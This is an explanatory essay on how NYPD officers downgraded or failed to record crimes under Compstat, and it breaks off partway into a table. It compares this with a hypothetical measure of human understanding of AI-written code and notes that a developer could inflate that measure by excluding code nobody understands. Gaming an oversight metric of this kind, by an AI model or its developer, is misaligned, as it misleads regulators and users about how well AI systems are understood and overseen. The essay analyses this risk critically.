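# Crime downgrading under Compstat, and how measures of human understanding of AI-built systems could be gamed the same way

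## How a crime becomes a statistic, and how a label can change the total

Crime downgrading means recording an offence in a less serious category than the facts support. For example, an officer might record a robbery as a theft, or a high-value theft as a low-value one. The offence stays in police files but is no longer counted among the serious crimes by which the press, the public and city hall judge the force. The practice has been controversial since 1994, when the New York City Police Department (NYPD) introduced Compstat, a management system that makes local commanders answer for their area's crime figures at regular meetings. Recorded crime in New York then fell steeply, and critics asked how much of the fall was due to downgrading rather than less crime. The same question can arise wherever an organisation is judged by a count of things it classifies itself. AI developers may soon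 be in that position if they have to show how much of their AI-written software people still understand.

### Compstat and the index crimes

In the 1970s and 1980s, few people judged a police force by its crime rate. Most criminologists, and even most police executives, thought the police could not control crime, as the sociologist Jerome Skolnick recalled in the introduction to Smith and Purtell's *Managing Crime Counts* (2006), a study of how the NYPD checks its crime data. Forces instead cited their response times and the share of crimes they solved. William Bratton, New York's police commissioner, broke with this approach when he started Compstat. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) lists Compstat's components: computer maps, data-driven reports, regular meetings, managers who answer for results, and a focus on index crime.

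An index crime is one of the serious offences that make up the headline crime figure. The term comes from the FBI, which collects counts from police forces across the United States and for many years combined a few categories into a single Index. New York's figure covers seven offences: murder, rape, robbery, felony assault, burglary, grand larceny (mostly thefts of property worth more than $1,000) and grand larceny of a motor vehicle. The NYPD publishes counts of other felonies, misdemeanours and violations in separate tables, which get much less attention.

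Time's *One Good Apple* (January 1996) describes a Compstat meeting at police headquarters. The chief of department, Louis Anemone, told Captain Thomas Lawrence, who ran the 10th Precinct in Manhattan, that robberies were up. Jack Maple, a deputy commissioner, circled a string of muggings along Ninth Avenue on a map and asked what Lawrence was doing about the people responsible. Lawrence faced this questioning even though recorded crime in his precinct had fallen 15 percent the year before. Commanders who arrived without a strategy fared worse. Bratton replaced half of all precinct commanders, though those who kept their jobs had more freedom to run their precincts than their predecessors.

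A commander could lose a post over conduct at the meeting. According to the website NYPD Confidential, a 33-year veteran named Peters lost the 19th Precinct and went to the 25th, in Harlem, after he refused to tell the chiefs where a suspect was. He feared reading it in the newspapers the next day. The meetings continued after Bratton's first term. The Manhattan Institute's *How Precision Policing Made New York Even Safer* describes staff from several precincts travelling to headquarters every Thursday to explain how they were handling conditions in their commands. Other forces also adopted Compstat. In a 2011 survey that Eterno and colleagues cite, 79 percent of the 166 police agencies that replied were using it.

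### One theft, from the call to the published total

Smith and Purtell give the example of a visitor to New York who leaves a suitcase at the curb while hailing a taxi, looks around, and finds it gone. Several people have to make a decision about the suitcase before the theft appears in the published total, and any of those decisions can keep it from being counted.

The victim first decides whether to call the police. Many never do, and a yearly national survey of households has shown that for some crimes, including rape, most victims do not. Suppose a victim calls 911 and says that someone has robbed her. The operator enters a description of the incident, and a patrol car goes out. The officer who arrives radios back a classification, which is added to the record of the call, and then writes a rough first report, called a "scratch" report. Department policy is to keep the scratch report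 even after the officer completes a formal complaint report.

If the officer never completes the formal report, the theft never enters the crime figures. Failing to record something that the rules treat as a crime is called under-recording. Moskos (2010), in *Juking the Stats*, imagines a tourist who reports a robbery just before catching a flight to Germany. The police record it as lost property, and the tourist isn't there to object. Radio records offer some protection, because NYPD auditors picked calls at random, checked the paperwork from the call to the decision on whether to file a report, and contacted the people involved. A victim who stops an officer on the street may leave no such record.

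Officers also have honest reasons to doubt a report. Some tourists want a police report for an insurance claim, and some drivers report a leased car stolen because they have driven it too many miles. The NYPD trained officers to question victims closely, partly to find patterns in crime. Smith and Purtell concede that this questioning could look like an effort to discourage victims, and that without checks officers could use it for that purpose.

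The police then choose the offence. No thief confronted the visitor, so this is a larceny and not a robbery, whatever she told the operator. Under the New York statute on Justia's *Grand Larceny in the fourth degree* (2014) page, a theft is a felony if the property is worth more than $1,000. It is also a felony, at any value, if the thief takes a credit card or takes something from the victim's person. Stealing a bag from someone's shoulder can therefore be a felony when stealing the same bag from the curb is not. A bank card in the suitcase's side pocket could also be enough to make this theft a felony.

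Suppose the thief took no card, only two business suits bought two years ago. The New York State Senate's *Larceny; value of stolen property* sets their value at the market value at the time and place of the theft, or at replacement cost if market value cannot be satisfactorily established. If neither method works, the property is treated as worth less than $250, according to FindLaw's *Larceny; value of stolen property* page. The used suits might fetch $300 second-hand and cost $1,200 to replace. An officer who finds a second-hand price records a misdemeanour, one who cannot find a price and uses replacement cost records a felony, and one who gives up on valuing the suits records a misdemeanour. The victim may push the figure up for an insurance claim, while a commander facing a Compstat meeting has reason to want it lower.

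Police can also lower the count by merging several crimes into one. American forces follow a hierarchy rule, under which only the most serious offence in an incident enters the total. The rule prevents double counting, but it loses information even when everyone applies it honestly, and it gives cover for merging crimes that should be counted separately. A police union magazine, quoted by Smith and Purtell, listed reporting a series of crimes as a single event among the ways to fake a fall in crime. For example, if a thief stole suitcases from three travellers at the same taxi rank over an afternoon, one report could turn the three thefts into one. The union had its own dispute with management, and a city councilman said at the time that such charges tend to surface during pay talks.

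A supervisor then reviews the report. In the NYPD of 2006, precinct and borough commands could review it again, as could two central units, the Quality Assurance Division and the Data Integrity Unit, which had the final say on classification. From January 1999 to the spring of 2005, a central team checked 233,537 reports. It moved 4,608 (2.0 percent) to a more serious category and 972 (0.4 percent) to a less serious one. Smith and Purtell saw the low error rate as a good sign and concluded that the NYPD had the most robust quality control of the forces they compared. But the team moved reports up nearly five times as often as it moved them down. Smith and Purtell also document that the auditors tended to read the criminal law more strictly than officers or prosecutors did. Either that or pressure from above would produce this imbalance, and the figures alone are not enough to tell them apart.

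A later review was less favorable to the police. In 2011 Commissioner Raymond Kelly asked three former federal prosecutors to examine the department's crime-reporting audits; one died during the work, and the other two finished it (Morganteen, 2013). They found that "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors had reviewed the reports. They suggested that supervisors either were not reviewing reports properly or, "in the worst light", were complicit (quoted by Eterno and colleagues).

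NYPD staff can reclassify a crime even after its label has been approved and entered in the system, using a follow-up form known as a DD5. This is often correct, for example when a suitcase reported stolen turns up in the hotel lobby. But the same form can turn a felony into a misdemeanour long after the victim has left, so the auditors sampled a disproportionately large number of these changes. Police in England and Wales can go further and make a no-crime decision, which cancels a recorded crime and removes it from the total.

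A published crime total depends on what the files hold on the day the numbers are drawn. The 2025 totals in the NYPD's *Seven Major Felony Offenses* (2026) reflect the records as of 19 January 2026. Even figures from 25 years ago can vary with the version of the records used. That table lists 28,202 robberies for 2001, while the weekly Compstat sheet that the NYPD (2026) issued in March lists 27,873. The difference of about 1 percent is probably innocent, the result of drawing the numbers at different times or from different files.

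Finally, changing the rules for what a category includes can lower its total without anyone altering a report. The FBI once left thefts of less than $50 out of its Index, but later began to count every larceny so that police forces would gain nothing by undervaluing stolen goods. Compstat kept a $1,000 threshold, so a $900 suitcase stolen in New York counts in the FBI's larceny figure but not in the one the precinct commander answers for. When identity theft became a separate crime, some forces took it out of the larceny category. The NYPD left it in, although moving it would have lowered the number of larcenies.

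### What a boundary is worth

Whoever labels a crime near a category boundary can change the total through a small difference in judgement. A theft of $1,001 adds one to the headline figure, while a theft of $999 adds nothing. Officers cannot measure a suitcase's value directly, so a lower estimate is hard to disprove. They also lose nothing by estimating low, and under Compstat they work for someone whose job may depend on the total.

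Grand larcenies are so numerous that relabelling a small share of them can noticeably change the total for major crime. The NYPD recorded 121,652 crimes in its seven major felony categories in 2025, of which 48,061, about 40 percent, were grand larcenies and 309 were murders. Each crime counts once, so thefts affect the total far more than murders do. Between 2024 and 2025 the total fell by 2,238, or 1.8 percent. Relabelling about one grand larceny in twenty would have produced a fall of that size with no change in crime, though nothing suggests that this happened in 2025.

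Few people would notice the reclassified thefts among the misdemeanors, either. The NYPD's *Misdemeanor Offenses* table lists 86,489 petit larcenies (thefts below the felony line) for 2018, about twice that year's 43,558 grand larcenies. Another 2,400 would have raised the petit larceny figure by less than 3 percent, and no commander has to explain that table at a podium.

Assault has a similar boundary. New York law makes an assault a felony if it causes injury and involves a weapon or an object. NYPD auditors applied this literally and counted a scratch from a thrown telephone as a felony assault, which dismayed officers and prosecutors who thought a felony should involve at least a trip to the emergency room. According to a newspaper report that Time repeated, a Bronx commander set a much higher threshold, with officers under orders to make assault arrests only for broken bones, and not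 for fat lips or black eyes. Crimes in the category then plummeted in that precinct.

Some ambiguity in classifying thefts is unavoidable. Moskos notes that a stolen $2,000 laptop may sell on eBay for less than $1,000, so an officer can reasonably argue that the theft is a misdemeanour. Moskos also argues that downgrading does little harm if its rate stays constant. If police downgrade a tenth of all felonies every year, the felony count is too low but the trend is accurate. The trend becomes misleading when a commander downgrades a larger share than last year in order to show a fall. The next commander must then continue downgrading at the new rate to hold the figures level, or record crimes honestly and face an apparent crime wave.

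Smith and Purtell looked for downgrading in the larceny figures. If police were recording more and more grand larcenies as petit larcenies, grand larcenies should have shrunk as a share of all larcenies. Over 96 months between 1997 and 2005, the share stayed around 34.7 percent with no clear trend, and they concluded that the data were inconsistent with downgrading. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a flat share is evidence against increasing downgrading of thefts but would also appear if police had downgraded them at a constant rate throughout. The test also cannot detect thefts that were never recorded in either category.

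### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Social scientists had described this problem in general terms well before Compstat. In 1969 the American psychologist Donald Campbell warned of "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once statistics came into public use as social indicators. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a 1974 study of Washington's police figures, quoted his warning. In a 1976 paper, Campbell stated the law that now carries his name: "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ..." and the more apt it will be "to distort and corrupt the social processes ..."

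Campbell counted these as two laws and found evidence for both in police work. Some American forces were judged by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes they had solved (British forces call it the detection rate). Officers could inflate the rate by not recording a complaint, or by waiting to record it until they had solved the case. Campbell thought these evasions were hard to check because nobody else kept a record of the complaints.

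His other police example, from Jerome Skolnick's work in the 1960s, is worse. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to earlier unsolved burglaries, because each confession cleared a case, and the more he confessed to, the better his bargain. Skolnick believed that many such burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. If he was right, the indicator damaged justice itself, because guilty men got shorter sentences for lying and the police stopped looking for whoever committed the other burglaries.

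Campbell called crime rates in general "very corruptible indicators" and cited the Washington study, in which the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was to corrupt the crime figures. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one comparison suggests that figures are more likely to be corrupted when more depends on them. In Chicago, few people trusted the vote count despite its many safeguards, while people widely believed the census, which had hardly any. Campbell thought the public was right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, while until recently the census had decided very little.

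Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to steer the economy by targeting measures of the money supply that had until then moved predictably with it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that these relationships broke down most severely for the measures that central banks had targeted. "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." he told a conference in Sydney in 1975. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line. Later research gave it some support. A 1986 survey, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, reports a comparison of several developed economies in which targeted measures of money behaved differently from untargeted ones.

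Goodhart's law can apply even when the original pattern was real. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a real regularity may still depend on the institutions in place when people gathered the data. In police records, the regularity is the link between thefts that happen and thefts that appear in the total. That link can hold for years while nobody's career depends on the number, which is one reason a good track record from before Compstat is weak evidence that later figures are accurate. Campbell's version of the law is more useful for crime statistics because it covers people's motives for distorting the figures and the harm they do in the process.

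### Counts that should fall and ratios that should rise

Reclassification gaming means improving a measure by changing what is counted, or under which label, while the thing it measures stays the same. The method depends on the kind of measure. The index crime total is meant to fall, so a police force games it by keeping offences out of the count. Excluding any one offence, such as a burglary, lowers the total by one, whether or not it was solved.

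Police are supposed to raise the detection rate, which is the number of solved crimes divided by the number of recorded crimes. Because it is a ratio, it can be manipulated in more ways than a simple count. For example, a precinct that has solved 20 of its 100 recorded crimes has a detection rate of 20 percent.

| What the precinct does | Solved | Recorded | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
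| Nothing | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Persuades a suspect to admit 10 more of the recorded crimes | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Cancels 20 unsolved crimes | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Adds 20 offences that arrive already solved | 40 | 120 | 33% |

The second row shows Skolnick's burglar. Police can easily produce this result because a crime "cleared by arrest" is, as *The Effect of the Police on Crime* puts it, "whatever the police say it is". In the third row, the precinct has reduced the number of recorded crimes without solving any more. This raises the rate only if the precinct cancels a larger share of unsolved crimes than of solved ones, since cancelling equal shares would leave the rate at 20 percent. Someone checking for this kind of gaming should therefore ask whether the cancelled cases were harder to solve than the ones that stayed.

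The practice in the last row would backfire on a commander judged by the number of recorded crimes. Some offences, such as fare evasion, come to light only when an officer makes an arrest, so each one is recorded with a suspect already identified. Adding them raises both the number of recorded crimes and the detection rate. A force can therefore improve its detection rate by adding easy cases as well as by hiding hard ones, and readers who see only the percentage cannot tell whether it has done either.

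A measure of how well people understand AI-built systems would be a ratio of this sort. This comprehension indicator would be the share of in-scope AI-built items that some person has been shown to understand. An item is in scope if the measure covers it, and AI-built if it is written, designed or run mainly by an AI system, though where "mainly" begins is open to dispute. Such an indicator would be useful because AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company was merging in May 2026, and Fortune (2026) had reported similar figures in January. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. If engineers cannot read everything, a company, its customers and its regulators have good reason to ask how much of the system anyone still understands well enough to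 find a fault in it or change it safely. No laboratory is known to have gamed such a figure, and the risk is an inference from the police cases. But a developer that drew up its own list of in-scope items would control the denominator, and could raise the percentage by leaving out the code that nobody understands.

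## New York: serious crimes recorded as lesser ones

By 2013 the NYPD's own investigators had documented cases in which officers recorded serious crimes as lesser ones or did not record them at all. People still disagreed about how often this happened and whether commanders encouraged it. The critics' evidence comes mostly from retired commanders who answered surveys and a serving officer in Brooklyn who secretly taped his supervisors. The department's defence is based on its audits, which found few errors in the reports that officers filed.

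### How a felony drops out of the count

The simplest technique is to lower the recorded value of stolen goods. The committee that reviewed the department's audits in 2013 described a desk officer who scratched out the values of stolen items to bring the total below the $1,000 felony line. The New York Times story reposted in *Report Finds NYPD Crime Statistics Are* (2013) quotes the passage. An officer who instead looks for a lower price before filling in the form leaves no visible trace on it.

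Officers can also split a crime into lesser offences. One retired officer told Eterno and colleagues about "a clear robbery" that was recorded as a larceny and an assault, both misdemeanours. Someone had justified this by saying that it made no difference because the victim could not identify the robber. The split removed a robbery from the index and added two offences to the misdemeanour tables, which fewer people read. Splitting would work for thefts too. Stealing goods worth $1,800 is one felony, but recording the theft in two reports of $900 each would turn it into two misdemeanours.

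For some offences, the label depends on what the offender intended. Burglary and criminal trespass both involve entering a building unlawfully, but burglary also requires that the intruder meant to commit a crime inside. Another retired officer wrote that a commander might therefore "suggest" that a burglary was a trespass. NYPD Confidential reported that police in Upper Manhattan recorded an attempted rape as criminal trespassing and then gave the case a low priority. The attacker committed about half a dozen more sexual attacks before police caught him.

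A deliberate downgrade is often hard to tell from a mistake. Sergeant Robert Borrelli gave 12 crime reports to the department's Quality Assurance Division because he believed they had been deliberately downgraded. One recorded a strangulation with a scarf as a misdemeanour assault, and another recorded the attempted shooting of a taxi driver as reckless endangerment. The division agreed that four of the 12 were misclassified, but Commissioner Kelly said that it had found Borrelli's allegations unsubstantiated, according to ABC11's *Cmsr. Kelly speaks out on crime stats investigation*. Both statements can be true, because a wrong label does not prove intent. The four errors also cannot be used to estimate the precinct's error rate, because Borrelli chose the reports.

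Recording stolen goods as lost property removes the crime from the statistics. The 2013 committee found a lost-property report for someone who had "lost" belongings after an assault by several people. Other cases are less clear. When Sandra Ung's wallet disappeared at a Starbucks in Chinatown, she believed it had been stolen but could not prove it. She later discovered that the police had recorded it as "missing in an unknown manner," according to Truthout's *NYPD Leave Offenses Off the Books to Keep Crime Rates Down*. The officer noted in the report that nobody had bumped into her, which is relevant if the officer was trying to decide whether a pickpocket was involved.

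Lost-property reports rose by 44 percent between 1997 and 2004, with nearly half of the increase in the last two years, according to NYPD figures in The Village Voice's *Something's Missing*. The Voice suspected that police were recording thefts as lost property, and the figures are consistent with that. But far more people carried mobile phones in 2004 than in 1997, so New Yorkers may also have lost more things.

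The police can also discourage the victim from filing a report. Robert Zink, the police union's treasurer, also included making "the victims feel like criminals" in his 2004 list, in the union's magazine, of ways to fake a fall in crime. Retired officers described telling victims that they had to come to the station house or go to the precinct where the crime took place. Subordinates in the 50th Precinct told Newsday that their commander personally reviewed complaints two or three times to see whether they were felonies or could be recorded as something less. Recorded crime there fell 26 percent in three years, then rose 11 percent in the ten weeks after the commander left, though that is a short period and crime may have risen for other reasons. *Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D* cites these union and newspaper accounts on behalf of an officer who was suing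 the city.

### What retired officers remembered

John Eterno is a criminologist and retired NYPD captain, and Eli Silverman is an emeritus professor at John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York. According to a review of their book, Rutgers' *The Crime Numbers Game*, they accept that serious crime in the city fell very substantially but question whether it fell as much as the official figures show. To find out how common manipulation was, they asked people who no longer depended on the department for a job.

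An anonymous questionnaire sent in 2008 to all retired members of the Captains Endowment Association, the union for captains and higher ranks, drew 491 completed replies. Of these respondents, 160 knew of changes to crime reports. Among the 160, 53.8 percent called the changes highly unethical and 23.8 percent called them moderately unethical. Together, these two groups come to about 124 people, or a quarter of everyone who replied. The other 36 saw less wrong with the changes, and some of them may have been thinking of honest corrections.

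In the survey, 42.5 percent of commanders who had served after 1994, under Compstat, remembered strong pressure to increase arrests, compared with 16.5 percent of those who had not. Eterno and Silverman wrote on their blog, in *Our Most Recent Comments*, that commanders also thought their superiors had cared less about accurate crime data under Compstat than before it. Soon after newspapers covered the survey in February 2010, the union's president warned members that the department would make an example of anyone caught intentionally misclassifying a crime report. Silverman and Eterno give no response rate for this survey in their expert report, so it is hard to tell how well the 491 respondents represent retired commanders in general.

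Their second survey, in March 2012, covered all ranks. With Arvind Verma, a criminologist at Indiana University, they emailed 4,069 retired officers whose addresses were in the NYPD's database of retirees. They received 1,962 replies, a response rate of 48.2 percent. Removing people who had retired before 1981 or had not given a usable retirement year left 1,770 officers. About 60 percent had been police officers or detectives, and 6 percent captains or above.

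The main question was whether officers had "personal knowledge" of crime reports changed to make the numbers look better. Respondents also rated, from 1 to 10, how much pressure superiors had put on precinct staff to do various things.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew of at least one changed report | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Knew of five or more | 15% | 13% | 28% |
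| Pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade index crime | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

Three in ten officers who left before Compstat knew of changed reports, so Compstat did not introduce the practice. The share was only slightly higher among those who retired during its first eight years, and with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance. It was much higher among those who retired from 2002 onward, when Michael Bloomberg was mayor and Raymond Kelly was police commissioner. Eterno and colleagues suggest that recorded crime had fallen so far by 2001 that commanders found it harder to reduce it further honestly. On this account, the demand for ever lower crime figures was more of a problem than the Compstat meetings themselves.

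Pressure to report accurately rose when Compstat began and fell back later. This differs somewhat from the 2008 survey, in which commanders said accuracy had mattered less under Compstat than before. Perhaps the early Compstat leadership did insist on accurate reports, and the two surveys' respondents had served in different mixes of early and later Compstat years.

In a statistical model of the answers, pressure to downgrade was the strongest predictor of whether an officer knew of changed reports. Each additional point of pressure on the ten-point scale was associated with 36 percent higher odds of knowing about a changed report, after allowing for the officer's other answers. Rank, race, sex and education made no significant difference. The link between pressure and manipulation is plausible, but each officer reported both at the same sitting, and someone who has seen a superior change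 a report will probably also remember strong pressure to do it.

The comparison between periods has a problem that the paper does not discuss. The questionnaire asked anyone who had retired in 1994 or later to count only what they had seen since 1994. An officer who retired in 1995 could therefore report on at most two years, while one who retired in 2012 could have had eighteen. A longer period gives more chances to see a changed report, even if the practice is no more common. This probably explains some of the jump to 55.5 percent. It explains the increase in remembered pressure less well, because officers rated how strong the pressure was instead of counting incidents.

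The sample was also self-selected. The retirees in the database had volunteered to help the department in emergencies, and Eterno and colleagues argue that such volunteers would view the department more favourably. But officers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer an email that said the results would appear in the press and might influence policy. The first emails went out on 26 March 2012, less than three weeks after a newspaper published the department's secret findings about manipulation in Brooklyn. The publicity may have reminded officers of things they had seen years before, or changed how they interpreted them.

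The authors acknowledge that "personal knowledge" could be second-hand. More importantly, the survey counted officers who knew of changed reports, not the reports themselves, and an officer may see thousands of reports in a career. The answers suggest that many officers in many commands were familiar with manipulation, but they cannot show what share of crimes was downgraded.

### Adrian Schoolcraft and the 81st Precinct

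Evidence from Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in the 81st Precinct in Bedford-Stuyvesant, Brooklyn, was easier to check because it included dates, victims and supervisors' voices. He secretly recorded hundreds of hours of roll calls, conversations and street encounters between June 2008 and October 2009, as Our Time Press' *Village Voice Expose the NYPD Tapes Inside Bed-Stuy's 81st Precinct* recounts.

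At a roll call on 12 October 2009, a supervisor said that robberies had been "popping up" and told officers that if a victim did not want to go back to see the detectives, "then there is no 61 taken." A 61 is the formal complaint report. Silverman and Eterno say the instruction clearly broke department rules. It would also have been almost impossible to detect from the records, because there would be no report whose crime classification an auditor could check.

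Schoolcraft met NYPD investigators for three hours that October and described more than a dozen cases. His superiors were not supposed to know about the meeting. Three weeks later, a deputy chief, Michael Marino, had him taken from his apartment to a psychiatric ward, where he spent six days. Schoolcraft recorded this as well. The Village Voice's *NYPD Tapes 4* (2010) reported that he was rational throughout and refused medical help, and that a police sergeant misled the hospital staff about what had happened. The department denied that the hospital stay was retaliation.

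After The Village Voice published the recordings in 2010, Kelly ordered an investigation. Investigators interviewed about 45 members of the precinct and examined hundreds of documents. They substantiated 11 of the 13 cases that Schoolcraft brought them and finished a 95-page report that June. The department kept the report secret until the Voice obtained a copy and described it in *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed* in March 2012.

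In one case, officers recorded an attempted robbery as a misdemeanour assault. Schoolcraft said that a sergeant had ordered the change because "We can't take another robbery." In another, three men beat a man and took his wallet and phone. The precinct recorded the case as lost property, on the ground that the victim did not feel he was the victim of a crime. Two officers had told him they would classify it this way because he could not identify his attackers. The victim had described the robbery in an email to Schoolcraft, so investigators could compare his account with the report.

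Police also failed to record some complaints. A sergeant sent an elderly burglary victim to a different precinct, and nobody took a report until a newspaper wrote about the case months later. A retired traffic agent went back repeatedly to ask for the complaint number for her stolen car, but nobody had entered her report in the computer. After a woman reported a robbery at knifepoint, a sergeant told officers that if no surveillance camera had recorded it, she was "going to be locked up." She gave up, and nobody filed a report.

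The investigators found 46 crimes that the precinct had mishandled in ways that kept them out of its statistics. Officers had misclassified 25, the reports for 16 were missing, and staff had never entered the other five in the computer system. Checking only how reports in the system were classified would therefore have missed 21 of the 46. In a seven-week sample, 7 percent of index crimes had not been entered. The investigators also found seven crimes that were first recorded as felonies, then changed to misdemeanours, and changed back to felonies long afterward.

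The investigators concluded that the pattern showed "a concerted effort to deliberately underreport crime in the 81st Precinct." They described supervisors scrutinising index crimes so closely that officers found it easier to take a report for a lesser offence, or no report at all. They did not find a written order from the precinct's commander, Deputy Inspector Steven Mauriello, but officers under that scrutiny could downgrade crimes without being told to.

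Mauriello denied any wrongdoing. In October 2010 the department charged him, two sergeants and two officers with internal offences, and the charges against the other four concerned a single robbery complaint, according to Police Magazine (2010). Roy Richter, president of the captains' union, said that the only manipulation charge against Mauriello was about one car theft, and that Mauriello had not misled investigators. Mauriello's lawyer called him "a fall guy." Richter also pointed out in Mauriello's defence that the department's crime-statistics audits had rated the precinct very highly. Given what the investigators found, those ratings are also evidence that the audits could miss a serious problem.

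The department said at the time of the charges that the tampering appeared to be isolated, NBC New York reported, but Eterno told The Village Voice that it was happening in every precinct. A single investigation cannot settle how widespread it was, particularly as investigators went to the 81st because an officer had complained. But police sources told the Voice that investigators had found similar practices elsewhere, and a separate inquiry found dozens of felonies recorded as misdemeanours in the 112th Precinct in Queens.

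In January 2012, Kelly also ordered all officers not to send victims to other precincts, delay crime reports, or reject a complaint because they expected prosecutors to drop the case. A department spokesman said the order had nothing to do with concerns about under-recording. That is hard to believe, because the practices it prohibited closely match the complaints from the 81st Precinct.

### The 2013 committee and the department's audits

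Kelly set up the Crime Reporting Review Committee, a panel of former prosecutors, in January 2011. At the time, the department maintained that downgrading happened rarely, if ever. It already had a well-regarded auditing unit, and Kelly said his goal was "a misclassification rate of zero," according to NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel*. The committee expected to take about six months, but Kelly did not release its report until July 2013.

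The committee reviewed the audits and did not investigate crimes itself. NYPD auditors checked reports that officers had already filed, including those in categories outside the index, such as petit larceny and lost property. An error in those categories could mean that an index crime was missing from the headline total, and the auditors' error rates could be used to estimate how many were missing. For example, if the police filed 80,000 petit larceny reports and 2 percent should have been grand larcenies, about 1,600 felonies would be missing from the total.

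The department could have a low error rate and still miss thousands of felonies, because there were about two petit larcenies for every grand larceny. If 2 percent of recorded petit larcenies were really grand larcenies, about 4 percent of grand larcenies would be hidden. Morganteen reports that the department knew its error rates but did not use them to adjust its published annual figures.

The auditors' results implied that the department had missed 2,312 grand larcenies in 2009, and adding them would have raised its figure by 4.6 percent. It had also missed an estimated 619 felony assaults that year, out of more than 16,000, and 782 in 2010, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). The committee recalculated the changes between the two years to include the missing crimes.

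| Change from 2009 to 2010 | As published | With estimated missing crimes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robbery | +4.8% | +5.4% |
| Felony assault | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Burglary | −4.3% | −4.0% |
| Grand larceny | −3.6% | −2.9% |

The corrections are small and none of them turns a fall into a rise, so they give little support to the idea that downgrading produced the whole decline in crime. But all four make the trend worse for the department, which means its undercount grew between 2009 and 2010 in every category. For grand larceny, the percentages imply that the undercount rose from 4.6 percent of the published figure to a little over 5 percent. About a fifth of the published fall would then be due to worse recording. These are estimates from samples over a single year, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

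The estimates also leave out crimes for which nobody filed a report. The committee said that most of the department's auditing effort went into finding "human error" and that few procedures would stop an officer who wanted to manipulate the figures. Officers could refuse to take a report, and supervisors could alter one in the station house before anyone entered it in the computer. An auditor reading a filed report can notice that a "lost" wallet disappeared during a beating, but has no report to check if an officer sent the victim away.

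The auditors' random checks of emergency calls could fill only part of this gap, because several of the victims in the 81st Precinct had gone to the front desk instead of calling. The audit figures are therefore best read as a minimum for the number of crimes missing from the index, and they cannot show how far the true number exceeds it.

The committee found the misconduct in the 81st Precinct substantiated and gave other examples of felonies marked down, but it could not say how many of the errors were intentional. NYPD Confidential later wrote that the committee had concluded downgrading was city-wide. That fits the committee's estimates of misclassified crimes, but the committee did not show that manipulation was a city-wide policy.

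The committee disagreed with Eterno and Silverman about motive. The officers and commanders it interviewed all said they felt no pressure from superiors to manipulate reports. Eterno objected that they came from four precincts the department had picked, and the committee could not compel anyone to give evidence or hand over documents. Serving officers also had reason to be careful when a panel appointed by their commissioner asked whether they had falsified records. The retirees had less to lose, but they were relying on memory, and nobody checked their accounts. The investigation in the 81st Precinct, where the department checked individual reports, is better evidence on pressure than either set of answers, although it covers only one precinct.

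One officer told the committee that he might inflate the figures, rather than lower them, near the end of the year so that his superiors would not expect too much of him the next year, according to *Here's Why the NYPD Changes Your Stolen Property to Lost Property*. A commander judged against last year's total has a reason to do this, because an unusually low figure becomes the next target. If other commanders did the same, some precincts would have reported too much crime in a good year and delayed reporting the improvement.

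The committee reached some conclusions that favoured the department. It called the auditing program "robust" and "professional," and one member, David Kelley, described it at the press conference as the most robust in the country. That may be true, but many other forces may hardly check their figures at all, and a program can be better than theirs while missing much of what happens before a report is filed.

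The committee recommended that the department write a standard for judging whether a report was correctly classified, and keep complete records of the reports that auditors reviewed in high-risk categories. It also wanted a formal outside review of the audits, more openness about error rates, and more accountability for officers and supervisors responsible for the worst errors. The department had promised to retrain officers who made "egregious" errors but had no way of tracking whether it did. It had sometimes consulted prosecutors about serious cases, but none had led to criminal charges by the time the committee reported. Kelly said the department would adopt the recommendations.

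These measures would make it riskier to mislabel an existing report, but a classification standard does not help when an officer sends someone home without taking a report. Outside review is the measure most relevant to missing reports, and even it would help only if the reviewers looked for victims.

The NYPD's published figures can change considerably after they first appear. In an analysis for Vital City, retired NYPD deputy inspector John Hall compared the department's first monthly figures with later versions. According to Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC, but the NYPD's audited stats often*, the department revised subway crime upward by an average of about 2.2 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, and by 11.2 percent in 2025. It first reported 135 subway crimes for February 2025 and had raised the figure to 162 a year later.

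An upward revision is not evidence of manipulation, because some victims report late and an audit that corrects downgraded crimes also raises the total. The FBI now waits three months before releasing monthly data to allow time for revisions. New York announces its figures within days and compares them with the updated figures for the same month a year earlier. If the police first counted 135 subway crimes in a month and later revised the count to 162, and the same happened a year later, they would compare the second year's initial 135 with the first year's updated 162 and announce a 17 percent fall, although crime had not changed.

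## New York: how much of the fall in crime was real

Both sides in the New York dispute agree that crime fell a long way, but they disagree on how far. The surveys of retired officers and the Brooklyn investigation cannot settle this, because they do not show what share of the city's crimes the police hid. A more direct test is to compare the police figures with a count that someone else keeps, such as death records, insurance claims or hospital visits. If the police hide a growing share of crimes, their figures should fall faster than the outside count.

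For the comparison to be reliable, the police must have no influence over the outside count, the count should cover much the same events, and its compilers must not change their methods during the period compared. In New York, only the murder records come close to meeting all three conditions.

### How a growing bias creates a false fall

Moskos pointed out that downgrading distorts a crime trend only when the rate of downgrading changes. The table shows how large the distortion can be in a hypothetical city with 10,000 felonies every year.

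| Year | Actual felonies | Recorded if police always downgrade 10% | Recorded if police downgrade a growing share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 (10% downgraded) |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,800 (12%) |
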